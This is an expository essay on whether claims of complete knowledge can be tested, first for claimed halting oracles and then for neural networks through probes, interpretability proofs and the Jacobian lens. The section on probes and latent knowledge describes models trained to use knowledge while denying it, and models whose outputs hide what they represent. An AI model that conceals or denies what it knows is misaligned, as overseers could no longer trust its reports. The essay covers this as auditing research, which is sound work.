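Suppose we draw 3,000 questions at random from a large collection with known answers, and the box gets all of them right. If its error rate on the collection were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, that is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So we can be 95% confident that the error rate on this collection is below about 0.1%. To lower the bound to one in a million, we would need about three million questions, and no number of questions lowers it to zero.

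The bound applies only to the collection we sampled, where every question has a known answer. If the questions are about which programs halt, we know the answer for a program only if we have seen it halt or have a proof that it never will. An ordinary computer could also get all 3,000 right by running each program for as long as we did and searching for proofs as far as we did. The box's error rate on questions that nobody has settled could still be 50%. We could record its answers to open questions and wait for mathematicians to settle some of them, but this would only add to the settled questions.

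### A claimed halting oracle

Suppose the makers say the box is a halting oracle, which correctly tells us whether any given program ever halts. If the box answers "never halts" for a program that does halt, running the program until it stops exposes the error. If it answers "halts" for a program that runs forever, running the program never exposes the error, because at every stage it might still halt later. We can sometimes prove that a program never halts, but no consistent theory with listable axioms proves this for every program that never halts.

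Leitsch and colleagues show why asking the box to supply a proof with each answer doesn't solve the problem. An algorithm can list the members of some sets, such as the set of programs that halt, even though no algorithm can decide membership in them. If a proof system proves membership for exactly the members of such a set, no computable function of a member's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Otherwise, we could decide membership by checking all the proofs up to that limit. Some proofs that a program halts must therefore be enormously long compared with the program.

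### Asking for numbers as well as verdicts

We can remove the asymmetry by requiring the box, whenever it answers "halts", to also give a number of steps within which the program halts. We can then run the program for that many steps to check the answer. If such a *constructive halting oracle* is wrong about any program, we can expose the error in a finite time, so the claim is falsifiable. The claim also goes beyond ordinary computation, since no algorithm gives correct answers of this kind for every program.

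The same idea works for more complicated sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture. If the box affirms the conjecture, we name a number x and the box must produce a pair of twin primes above x. If the box denies it, the box must name an x above which there is no such pair, and we search for one. If the box is wrong, some finite exchange will expose the error.

For a sentence of any grade, the box chooses whether to defend it as true or as false, and we take the other side. Each side names numbers as the quantifiers require, until only a calculation is left to decide the winner. Logicians call this *game semantics*. If the box has chosen the wrong side, we can win whatever moves it makes. We may not know the winning moves, but if the box always makes the same move in the same position, we can replay the game and try every series of moves until we win. It seems, then, that we can falsify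 even a claim to decide every arithmetical sentence.

This argument assumes that each reply is an ordinary natural number, but a box that sends a number digit by digit might never finish. Suppose the box answers from the completion C, which contains PA and the false sentence that PA is inconsistent. It would answer that the program searching PA's theorems for a contradiction halts. If we asked for the number of steps, the box could send digits forever, because C settles every digit of this number. However long we waited, we would have seen only finitely many digits, so we couldn't tell whether the number was infinite or just very long.

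Asking first for the number of digits doesn't help, because the box could also take forever to send that number. We could limit the length of replies, but a genuine oracle would also exceed any limit that we can compute. Toby Ord's survey *Hypercomputation* discusses the *shift function*, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given size runs. No computable function is an upper bound for it. The objection therefore holds for any real box that sends its numbers as digits. To make the claim falsifiable, we need to restrict the box to replies of fixed length.

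### Arbitration oracles

Call a program *binary* if it outputs 0 or 1 whenever it halts. An *arbitration oracle* takes any binary program and always replies with a bit. The reply must be the program's output if the program halts, but can be either bit if it never halts. We could build such an oracle from a halting oracle by asking whether the program halts, running it if it does, and replying 0 if it doesn't.

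The claim that a box is an arbitration oracle is falsifiable, because the box can be wrong only about programs that halt. If it returns 0 for a program that outputs 1 after a million steps, anyone can run the program for a million steps and see the mistake. For some programs, finding a mistake this way can take longer than the age of the universe, but the time is always finite.

No algorithm is an arbitration oracle. The proof uses a program that flips the oracle's answer about itself:

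1. Suppose that an algorithm O is an arbitration oracle.
2. Let N be a program that obtains its own code, runs O on that code, and outputs the opposite bit. Kleene's theorem guarantees that we can write such a program.
3. Since O always replies, N always halts with a bit.
4. O's reply about N must therefore equal N's output. But N outputs the opposite of O's reply, which is a contradiction.

A noncomputable oracle avoids the contradiction, because an ordinary program can't run it.

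An arbitration oracle also lets us complete PA by Lindenbaum's method, assuming PA is consistent. For each sentence A, we write a program that searches for proofs from PA and the sentences accepted so far. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof of A first and 0 if it finds a proof of ¬A first. If the oracle returns 1 for this program, we accept A; otherwise we accept ¬A. When A or ¬A is already provable, the program halts and the oracle must return the same output, so we never introduce a contradiction.

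Conversely, any consistent completion of PA gives us an arbitration oracle, just as it gave us a table of answers for the program in Levin's proof. Arbitration oracles are therefore exactly as powerful as completions of PA. We can use them to complete any consistent theory with listable axioms, including set theory if it is consistent.

### Why consistent guessing is easier than halting

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the same task in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011) and called it the *consistent guessing problem*. He used it to give a short proof of Rosser's theorem. If an r.e. theory that can describe programs were complete and consistent, an algorithm could solve the problem by searching for a proof or disproof of "this program outputs 1". No algorithm can solve the problem, so no such theory exists.

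Aaronson then asked whether consistent guessing is as hard as the halting problem. In the comments Andy Drucker offered a proof that it is easier, found a gap in it, and replaced it with another. Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, gives a different proof:

1. A program that can consult a halting oracle can't always determine whether other programs of this kind halt. Turing's argument about ordinary programs still works when all the programs can consult the oracle.
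2. Suppose that a single method could recover a halting oracle's replies from any arbitration oracle. We could then convert every program that consults a halting oracle into one that consults an arbitration oracle. The original program would halt exactly when the converted program halted with every arbitration oracle.
3. If a program halts with every arbitration oracle, a finite search can confirm this. Taylor writes down axioms, which an algorithm can list, about the oracle's replies and the program's successive states. "The program halts" follows from these axioms exactly when the program halts with every arbitration oracle.
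4. The statement that the converted program halts with every arbitration oracle is therefore Σ1, and a halting oracle can decide every Σ1 statement. It could then tell us which programs that consult a halting oracle halt, which step 1 rules out.

The result also follows from the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972. The theorem implies that some arbitration oracle is so weak that the halting problem for programs that consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Drucker's second proof shows more generally that no noncomputable set can be computed from every arbitration oracle. This is the fact about completions of PA that Levin credited to Muchnik.

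### What questions cannot refute

A tester can never be sure of catching every false halting oracle, even with unlimited questions. We can show this by adding to PA a symbol O for the box's replies and the axiom that O(n) is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. We can use an arbitration oracle to complete this theory. For each n, the completed theory contains either O(n) = 1 or O(n) = 0, and we can build a box that gives these replies.

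A tester who reasons in PA can't catch this box. Its replies, the axioms of PA and the statement that it is a halting oracle all belong to one consistent theory, so she can't derive a contradiction from them. But if we start with an arbitration oracle that is too weak to solve the halting problem, the box isn't a halting oracle and must make mistakes. As with the completion C, every mistake is a case where it wrongly says that a program halts.

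The same construction works for any other property we can state in arithmetic with the added symbol O, such as deciding every Σ2 sentence. If PA already refutes the claim that the box has this property, we don't need to ask it anything. Otherwise, an arbitration oracle lets us build a box whose replies never refute the claim. PA can still expose many false claims, for instance when a box contradicts itself. But if PA could expose every box that lacked the property, the box we built would have to have it, so the property would require no more power than an arbitration oracle has. Arbitration oracles are therefore the upper limit of what we can falsify by asking questions with one-bit answers.

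One objection is that consistency with PA is the wrong standard, because we might have good reasons to accept a stronger theory. For example, set theory proves that PA is consistent, so we can use it to expose the box that answers from C. But an arbitration oracle can also complete set theory with the added symbol O, which gives us a different box that we can't expose using set theory. The same is true of any consistent theory with listable axioms.

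An arbitration oracle of her own may help the tester if it is independent of the box. It can't guarantee that she catches every false claim, because a single arbitration oracle could supply both the box's replies and her oracle's, and make them agree. Suppose the box says that a program halts when it doesn't. She changes the program so that it would output 1 if it halted, and asks her oracle about the changed program. If the oracle replies 0, she has caught the box, because the reply would have to be 1 if the program halted. An arbitration oracle may give either reply about a program that never halts, so for every box that wrongly says "halts", some arbitration oracle would expose it. If two genuine arbitration oracles disagree about a program, it also follows that the program never halts. To rely on this method, though, she has to know that her own oracle is genuine, and she can't confirm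 that by asking questions either.

### Whether we should believe a claim that we cannot test

A Bayesian could say that refutation is too strict a standard. A box that has passed every test might be a halting oracle, or it might use a weaker oracle to complete a theory and then answer according to that theory. The first explanation is simpler, so the Bayesian would give it a higher probability. One reply is that this preference is only a constant factor in the prior odds. Further tests don't change the odds as long as the weaker box agrees with a real halting oracle on every question we can check. Someone who accepts Levin's postulate would also consider both explanations very unlikely from the start.

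We might still hope that our confidence would approach the truth as we asked more questions. Let h be the function that a halting oracle computes, with 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". Suppose an algorithm read the box's replies one after another and updated a probability that the box computes h. We want this probability to approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. No algorithm can do this, because we could then compute h as follows:

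1. If the box really computes h, there is some step N after which the probability always stays above one half.
2. With any other replies, the probability falls to one half or below at some step after N.
3. To compute h for a given program, we go through longer and longer finite tables of possible replies, and reject every table that makes the probability fall in this way.
4. Each reply is a single bit, so there are only finitely many tables of each length. At some length we have therefore rejected every table that is wrong about the given program. The tables that remain give the value of h.

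The same proof works for any noncomputable function with values 0 and 1. A narrower question can be easier to settle. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* describes an algorithm that takes repeated independent measurements and eventually settles, with probability 1, whether their mean belongs to a given noncomputable Δ2 set of natural numbers. This doesn't conflict with the proof, because the question is about one number rather than infinitely many replies. The paper concludes that if a theory predicts a noncomputable process, we may have to choose between believing the theory and insisting that this prediction be falsifiable.

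Physical theory might justify trusting a box in a way that questioning it can't. Ord argues that we can only really know that a process produces the bits of the halting problem if our best physical theory predicts it. In a 2004 exchange, *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, he disagreed with Timothy Chow, who held that computations we can verify by finite observations give a certainty that others can't. Chow replied that if no experiment could distinguish two physical theories, we would have to choose between them on weaker grounds than refutation. The two positions are compatible on this point. A well-tested theory could make it reasonable to believe that a box is a halting oracle, but the belief would depend on extending the theory to cases we can't check.

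### Provers who argue for their answers

The box's answers can also be evidence for a claim, as in an example that Leitsch and colleagues discuss. Suppose the box says that two graphs (networks of points and lines) have different structures, so that no relabelling turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one graph, shuffles its labels, and asks which graph it was. A powerful enough box can always answer correctly if the structures differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

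This is an *interactive proof*. The tester, called the verifier, has limited time, while the box, called the prover, may have unlimited computing power. With one prover, the verifier can check answers to exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check answers to a probably much larger class of problems, called NEXP, because he can compare the provers' answers, as a detective does with suspects questioned separately. This test is also stronger than the ones that worried Finney, because even a fast algorithm for every NP problem could not solve all NEXP problems quickly.

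Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, examine the case where the two provers share entangled particles. Measuring these particles can give correlated results, but the provers can't use them to send messages. For example, suppose each prover receives a random bit and replies with a bit. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1 and match otherwise. Entanglement lets them win about 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% without it.

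Ji and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that turns any program into a game of this kind, with one question and one reply for each prover. If the program halts, the provers have strategies that win with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to it. If it never halts, no strategy wins with probability above 1/2. If the provers win ten games in a row, the verifier can be confident that the program halts, since their chance of doing this would otherwise be at most 1 in 1,024. The verifier's work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs.

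The proof starts with games in which the verifier runs the program for n steps and lets the provers win if it halts by then. These games take too long when n is large, so the proof compresses them:

- The verifier doesn't choose long questions himself. He makes the provers generate them by measuring their entangled particles, and uses other questions to test whether they measured correctly.
- He doesn't read long replies. The provers encode a proof that he would have accepted the replies, and he checks a few places in it.
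- These steps make cheating somewhat easier, so he plays many copies of the game at once to bring the chance of successful cheating back down.

Compression turns a game about 2^n steps into one that takes the verifier about as much work as a game about n steps. It preserves the difference between winning with certainty and winning at most half the time. The final game refers to its own compressed version. The verifier runs the program for a few steps and, if it hasn't halted, plays the compressed version of a later game, which covers more steps. If the program ever halts, the provers can win the first game. If it never halts, no finite amount of entanglement lets them win more than half the time.

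With two provers, the tester can expose a false "halts", which she couldn't do by questioning a single box. She asks them to support the answer by playing the game, and if the program never halts, they will probably lose within a few rounds. Their replies have limited length, so the problem of endless digits doesn't arise.

The method doesn't contradict the limit for boxes with one-bit answers, because it relies on the provers being physically unable to communicate. An algorithm could calculate communicating provers' best chance of winning any given game by checking every possible pair of questions and replies. If that chance were at most 1/2 for every program that never halts, the calculation would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Communicating provers must therefore have a better than 1/2 chance of winning for some programs that never halt. Winning shows only that the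 program halts, not that the provers are oracles, because an ordinary computer can find out that a program halts by running it.

Provers of this kind can't do the same for every program that never halts. An algorithm can search through strategies with more and more entanglement and will eventually find a good one if one exists. If the provers had good strategies for exactly the programs that never halt, this search would list those programs, which no algorithm can do.

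The preprint *MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) proves that this changes if we describe entanglement differently. In the usual description, each prover measures a separate part of a shared system. In the *commuting-operator* model, both may measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. Under this model, an algorithm can turn any program into a game that the provers can win with certainty if the program never halts, but less than half the time if it halts.

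Nobody knows whether such provers are physically possible. If they are, they could convince us that a program never halts even when we have no proof of it. Ji and colleagues describe a game that would in principle distinguish the two models, but Lin notes that the game's sets of questions and answers have around 10^20 members, far too many for an experiment. Neither kind of prover could confirm all of true arithmetic. The statements that one kind can confirm form an r.e. set, and those that the other kind can confirm form the complement of an r.e. set, but true arithmetic is neither.

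### Which parts of the claim we can test

A claim of complete knowledge has two parts: "I have an answer to everything" and "all my answers are true". The table shows whether, given enough time, asking questions can always refute each part if it is false.

| Claim about the box | Can we always refute it if it is false? |
|---|---|
| It answers every question within a stated time | Yes, with one question it fails to answer in time |
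| It eventually answers every question | No, because a late answer may still come |
| Its answers are consistent with each other and with PA | Yes, because a contradiction follows from finitely many answers |
| Whenever it says that a program never halts, it is right | Yes, by running the program |
| Whenever it says that a program halts, it is right | No, but two isolated, entangled provers would probably fail to defend a false answer |
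| All its arithmetical answers are true | No |

Asking questions can't confirm any of these claims, because each covers infinitely many questions. We can confirm some individual answers. If the box answers that a program halts, we may see it halt, and if it affirms a theorem, we may find a proof. But we can neither confirm nor refute other answers, such as a correct answer that a program never halts when this doesn't follow from any axioms we accept.

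Asking the box whether its answers are consistent also doesn't help, because a box that used Chao and Seraji's completion of PA would correctly answer yes while giving false answers to other questions.

If we know that the box is an ordinary computer, we can show without asking it anything that the two parts of the claim aren't both true. By Rosser's theorem, either it fails to answer some arithmetical question or its answers are inconsistent with Q. But we can't find out whether it is an ordinary computer just by asking it questions, because an ordinary computer with a long enough table could give any finite series of answers.

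## Inspecting a learned system for completeness

We can't tell whether a box is an ordinary computer by asking it questions, but we often can by opening it. Suppose we find an artificial neural network inside, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. Nobody writes down what the network should know, and we can't read what it has learned off the weights afterwards.

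The theorems of Tarski and Gödel apply to the network's answer set whatever kind of knowledge the network has, even if that knowledge is nonlinguistic. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, grants such a network a thin kind of know-how in the domain of its training. He denies that it has tacit knowledge in Polanyi's full sense, partly because "opacity alone is not tacitness".

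### A question that a known network gets wrong

A digital computer stores each of a neural network's weights in a fixed number of bits and computes the network's answers by multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. The weights file and the code that runs it therefore describe the network's answers completely, although not in a form we can understand. Together they are a finite program, so the answers are recursive.

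Suppose the network outputs yes or no for every arithmetical sentence, and we count each no as affirming the sentence's negation. By Rosser's theorem, its answers are inconsistent with Q. Searching through all proofs from Q and the network's answers will eventually produce a contradiction.

Since we have the network's code, we can also construct a question it answers wrongly by adapting the self-flipping program that ruled out computable arbitration oracles. Let N be a program that contains a copy of the network and runs it on the question of whether N outputs 1. N outputs 0 if the network outputs yes, and 1 if it outputs no. Either way N halts, Q proves what N outputs, and the network's answer contradicts Q. We could retrain the network to correct this answer, but we could then construct a new N for the retrained network.

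Real language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A sentence that described N in full would have to include all the weights, so it wouldn't fit. Could a network at least be right about every arithmetical sentence that does fit? Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because any finite set of truths is recursive, but a counting argument does:

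1. There are so many ways to assign yes or no to each string of 200 bits that some of these assignments take more than 10^57 logic gates to compute.
2. A short program can find the first such assignment by exhaustive search. Given a string x, it then halts if the assignment says yes to x, and otherwise runs forever.
3. The sentences "this program halts on x", one for each x, are all fairly short.
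4. A network that answered all of them correctly would be computing the assignment. No computer could do that much work for a single answer, even in the lifetime of the universe.

So any network we could actually run is wrong or silent about some arithmetical sentence short enough for it to read.

### Random choices, tools and further training

Language models usually choose each word at random, with probabilities that the network calculates, so the same question can get different answers. If the computer generates its "random" choices from a starting number, as most do, the whole system is still a program. If the choices are truly random, we can consider the answer that the network gives more than half the time, with some rule for ties. An algorithm can calculate this answer from the weights if replies have a maximum length, so the majority answers are recursive and the refutation applies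 to them. If we instead record whatever answer comes out for each sentence, the recorded answers contradict PA with probability 1, by Jockusch and Soare's theorem about algorithms that use random choices.

A network that is given a calculator or a proof checker is still a program, though a larger one, and N must then include a copy of the tool. By contrast, a network that passed every question to a genuine oracle outside the computer could answer them all correctly. Inspecting the network would show us only that it passes questions on, and we would still have to check the oracle.

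Continued training changes the network, so a defender might say that it corrects each mistake in time. Suppose an algorithm supplies the training examples and every answer eventually stops changing. The final answers are like those of a machine that keeps correcting its answers about which programs halt. They may be nonrecursive, and they could even form a consistent completion of PA, but they aren't true arithmetic. If people supply the examples, we can't draw this conclusion without assuming something about people. In both cases, each version we could stop and inspect is a finite program, and there is a question it fails to answer correctly.

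### Weights with infinitely many digits

The refutation applies only to networks that are programs, and some theoretical networks are not. In 1994, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag analysed recurrent networks, whose units feed their results back to one another. The weights are exact real numbers, and each unit computes a weighted sum, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. If all the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. With arbitrary real weights they can compute more, because a single weight can encode an infinite table.

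To see how, number the sentences of arithmetic and let w be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth digit in base 4 is 3 if sentence n is true and 1 if it is false. Write σ(x) for x cut off at 0 and 1. The network starts with q = w and calculates

b = σ(4q − 2).

If the first digit of q is 3, then q is at least 3/4 and b is 1. If the first digit is 1, then q is at most 1/2 and b is 0. So b is the first answer in the table, and

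4q − 2b − 1

is q with its first digit removed. After n rounds the network has read the answer to sentence n. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the two cases, which a unit needs because its output changes gradually.

The answer set of this network is true arithmetic. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks of this kind can decide any set of finite strings in exponential time, and some nonrecursive sets in polynomial time. Martin Davis objected that such a network only gives back the noncomputable information that somebody put into its weights. He seems right about where the network's power comes from, but his objection doesn't rule out a physical quantity with a noncomputable value.

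Suppose an engineer claims to have built this network, and we measure its weight to k digits. Infinitely many numbers begin with those digits. One continues with 1s forever, which makes it a fraction, so a network with that weight can compute only what an ordinary program can. Others encode tables with an error at the next digit. At best the measurement confirms the first k answers, which we could have obtained by querying the network. Watching the network run doesn't help either, because only finitely many digits can affect its output in any given number of steps.

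Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in the 1990s that common kinds of noise in the units, even at low levels, leave such a network no more powerful than a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Digital training can't produce w because it computes only fractions. Our only reason to believe in the unmeasured digits of w would be a physical theory that predicts them.

### Completeness over a stated range

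We can check whether a system's knowledge is complete if we specify which questions count without reference to the system, and if an algorithm can answer those questions. Otherwise, we could count only the questions the system already answers, and any system would qualify as complete.

Consider a network that looks at a chess position with a white king, a white rook and a black king, and says whether White can force a win. There are 64 × 63 × 62 ways to place the three pieces, and either side may be about to move, so there are at most 499,968 positions. Many of them are illegal. Leaving aside the rule that ends long games as draws, we can build a complete table by working backwards:

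1. Mark every position in which Black is checkmated.
2. Mark every position in which White is to move and can reach a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which Black is to move, has a legal move, and can reach only marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing. White can force a win in the marked positions and in no others.

We then run the network on every legal position and compare its answers with the table. If they all match, we have proved that the network is complete and correct over this range, whether or not we understand how it works. Any mismatch identifies a position the network gets wrong. The comparison can prove this only because the table comes from the rules of chess and not from the network's own answers.

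Tables also exist for endings with up to seven pieces, which have more than 400 trillion positions. At a million positions per second, a network would need over 13 years to evaluate them all. Chess as a whole also has finitely many positions, but far too many for anyone ever to list.

Some infinite ranges of sentences are decidable, such as the arithmetic of addition. We can compare the network with a decision procedure on these sentences, but finding no disagreement so far doesn't show there is none. To show that, we need a proof about the network's program that covers every sentence. No such proof exists for a network with a fixed limit on its computation, because Fischer and Rabin showed that the work needed to decide sentences about addition grows without limit as the sentences get longer.

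### Why there is no general checker

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no single program can check all the others. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on the answers a program gives. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could recognise every program that answers our chess endings correctly. For any program P, we can write a program P* that first runs P and then, if P halts, answers from the table. P* answers correctly exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

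P* may never answer, whereas a neural network always answers in a limited time. We can therefore check a fixed network on a finite set of inputs by running it on every one, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation. Over an infinite range, always answering isn't enough. Suppose P* instead answers the nth sentence about addition correctly if P is still running after n steps, and incorrectly if P has halted by then. This P* always answers, but it is right about every sentence exactly when P never halts, so checking it would still require deciding whether P halts.

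Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. We can still prove something about a particular program, as in the chess comparison. A programmer who writes a decision procedure can prove it correct because she knows why each step is there. With a learned system, somebody has to find those reasons after training.

### Probes and latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means extracting what a model represents about the world when its outputs leave some of it out. In their main example, a system guarding a diamond might register that a thief has taken it while the camera picture still looks normal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) lists early evidence that such gaps between what a model represents and what it outputs occur in practice. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that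 models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and Collin Burns and colleagues found directions in a model's internal state that track truth, using a method that didn't require statements labeled true or false.

Burns's method pairs each statement with its negation and searches for a direction that confidently gives opposite verdicts on the two. This tests for consistency, but consistent answers need not be true, as the false completions of PA show. Any feature that always separates a statement from its negation would pass the test.

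Most researchers instead train a *probe* on labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each question, the researchers give the model one correct and one incorrect answer and record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) at the last word. For each layer, they fit a probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts which answers are correct. They keep the layer whose probe predicts best on a separate set of questions and report that probe's scores on further questions.

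Recent results suggest that a model's output already reveals much of what probes find. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with the scores that a model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" just before it answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the difference between these scores achieved 0.887 to 0.980 at ranking valid items above invalid ones. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models failed mostly because their cut-off between yes and no was misplaced. Moving this cut-off, a single number, raised the smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 81% and the larger one's from 85% to 94%.

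Probes can also pick up the wording of a request. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predict from a model's activations which capabilities a request calls for. A probe of Llama 3.1 8B got all its labels right for 94.0% of requests on the main test, but for 60.5% of 220 requests with misleading wording. A classifier using only which words occurred fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The activations therefore carry more information than the wording does, though the main test overstated the probe's performance.

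Other researchers plant the knowledge themselves, so that they know what there is to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for instance, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques were to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, which doesn't require looking inside the model. These experiments show that an auditor can recover a planted secret, but finding one secret in an unfamiliar model doesn't show that there are no others.

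*MechELK* (2026), a preprint, reports a more powerful method that combines several tools for inspecting a model's internals. It finds latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. The other 21.7% are hard to interpret because the model may not have had the knowledge, or the method may have missed it.

A simple probe can miss knowledge that the network stores in a complicated form, but a more powerful probe may supply the knowledge itself. In an extreme case, a probe that contained a chess program could "find" the best move in a network that stores only the position of the pieces. So we can't show that a network lacks knowledge just by trying stronger probes. Training a probe also requires questions whose answers we already know. We can apply the trained probe to Goldbach's conjecture, but we have to trust that it still tracks truth in a case that nobody can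 check.

### Proofs from explanations of a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. Unlike a probe, such an explanation can support a proof about all inputs in a range. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all.

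The networks turned out to have a simple method. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each input number contributes to the output, gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number just below it. The network then copies whatever receives most attention. Three proofs use this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
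|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also treat groups of these inputs together, using the worst case in each group | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof depends on a fact about this type of network. The network is right about an input if it is right about every input that uses at most three of the original's numbers and keeps its largest number and its last one. The proof can therefore ignore most inputs, and running the network on every input would take about four million times as much computation.

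The guarantees get weaker because every proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose we simplify several parts of the network, each with a small error. The errors may largely cancel, but unless we know why, the proof must allow for the worst combination. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound could be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the guarantee worthless. They expect the problem to be serious for larger networks, since there may be no short explanation of why errors cancel.

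A claim of completeness needs a guarantee of exactly 100%. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.31% leaves open whether the network makes any mistakes. The exhaustive check settles this for these networks, and the result is mostly disappointing, since an average accuracy of 99.92% means about 13,000 wrong answers per network. Shorter proofs save work by giving up precision, which is worthwhile for showing that a system is usually right, but not for showing that it is always right.

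*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of work. It lists two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the automated discovery of circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task. The networks in the 2024 experiment had one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have, so the experiment falls far short of a proof about a model with billions of weights.

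### What a language model can put into words

We might hope to inspect a large model by reading what it is "thinking" as words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, 2026) introduces a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary and each layer, the lens finds a pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts, so that the lens shows which words the model is ready to produce in general and not just in one context. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

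The lens reveals much that the output doesn't. When the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens. These representations also affect what the model reports. The researchers asked it to think of, say, a sport, then replaced the pattern for that sport with the pattern for another. The model usually named the substitute.

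But the lens can read only a small part of the model's internal state. Typically about 25 word patterns are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens covers and the rest, the covered part had a median share of 6–7%. The model's reports depend on this small part. Exchanging it put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers exchanged the rest.

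The rest also affects what the model does. In one experiment, the model was given a text whose lines all break at about the same width. When it continued the text, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Exchanging the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model was using information about line width in a form that the lens couldn't detect.

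Someone who inspected the model with the lens while it was writing would have wrongly concluded that it had no information about line width. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows nothing meaningful, and the researchers say this may be because there is nothing to read there or because the lens fails. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which is often just part of a word. So although a reading of "seven" is good evidence that the model represents seven, an empty reading is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

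### Whether a system could inspect itself

Manca (2026), in *Knowledge and Information in Epistemic Dynamics*, claims to prove that no system can completely know itself. If so, a network couldn't fully inspect itself for outsiders who can't read everything in it. In his theory, each knowledge state stands for some other state, inside or outside the system, and never for itself. His theorem is that every system has some knowledge states that no knowledge state stands for.

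The theorem is false for infinite systems. A counterexample has knowledge states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where state 0 stands for something outside the system and each later state stands for the one before it. Every knowledge state then has another that stands for it, and all of Manca's conditions hold. The theorem is true for a finite system with at least one state that stands for something outside, because the remaining states are too few to stand for every state. But this argument assumes that each state stands for only one thing. A finite program can print its own complete code, and Alexander's machine also knows its own code.

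Manca also derives a version of Gödel's theorem, that some logical consequences of PA's axioms have no proof. This contradicts Gödel's completeness theorem.

So no general barrier prevents a network from describing itself completely, but such a description would tell us little about whether the network's knowledge is complete. The file of weights is already such a description, and we have difficulty working out from it which of the network's answers are true.

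### Complete beliefs that confirm themselves

A learned system might also be complete in a way that looks like success. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, use the construction behind the diagonal lemma to build beliefs that no observation will refute. They assume a universal language, such as any general programming language, in which every process has a description that an interpreter can carry out. Beliefs are descriptions in this language, and the interpreter turns them into predictions.

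One of the paper's results is about processes that depend on what somebody believes about them. For example, if enough people believe that a field of research is promising and well funded, it may attract the money and talent that make it so. The paper proves that for every such process there is a *self-confirming* belief, which predicts exactly what happens when somebody holds it, though it may have been false before anyone adopted it.

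This is compatible with the case of Bob, who always does the opposite of what Alice predicts. If the universal language is a programming language, a belief can be a program that runs forever without delivering a prediction. The self-confirming belief about Bob is such a program, so Bob has nothing to contradict. The construction therefore doesn't give us a system that always answers and is always right, and the network's answer about N remains wrong.

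The other result is about processes with hidden states. At each step the process receives an input, gives an output and moves to a new state that we may not be able to observe. The paper constructs an explanation that assigns a belief to each state. The belief predicts the output correctly, and when the process moves to a new state, the belief changes into the one assigned to that state. The explanation makes definite predictions, so it can be tested, but no test will ever refute it. The paper calls the explanation complete because it accounts for everything that will be observed, which is different from completeness in Gödel's sense.

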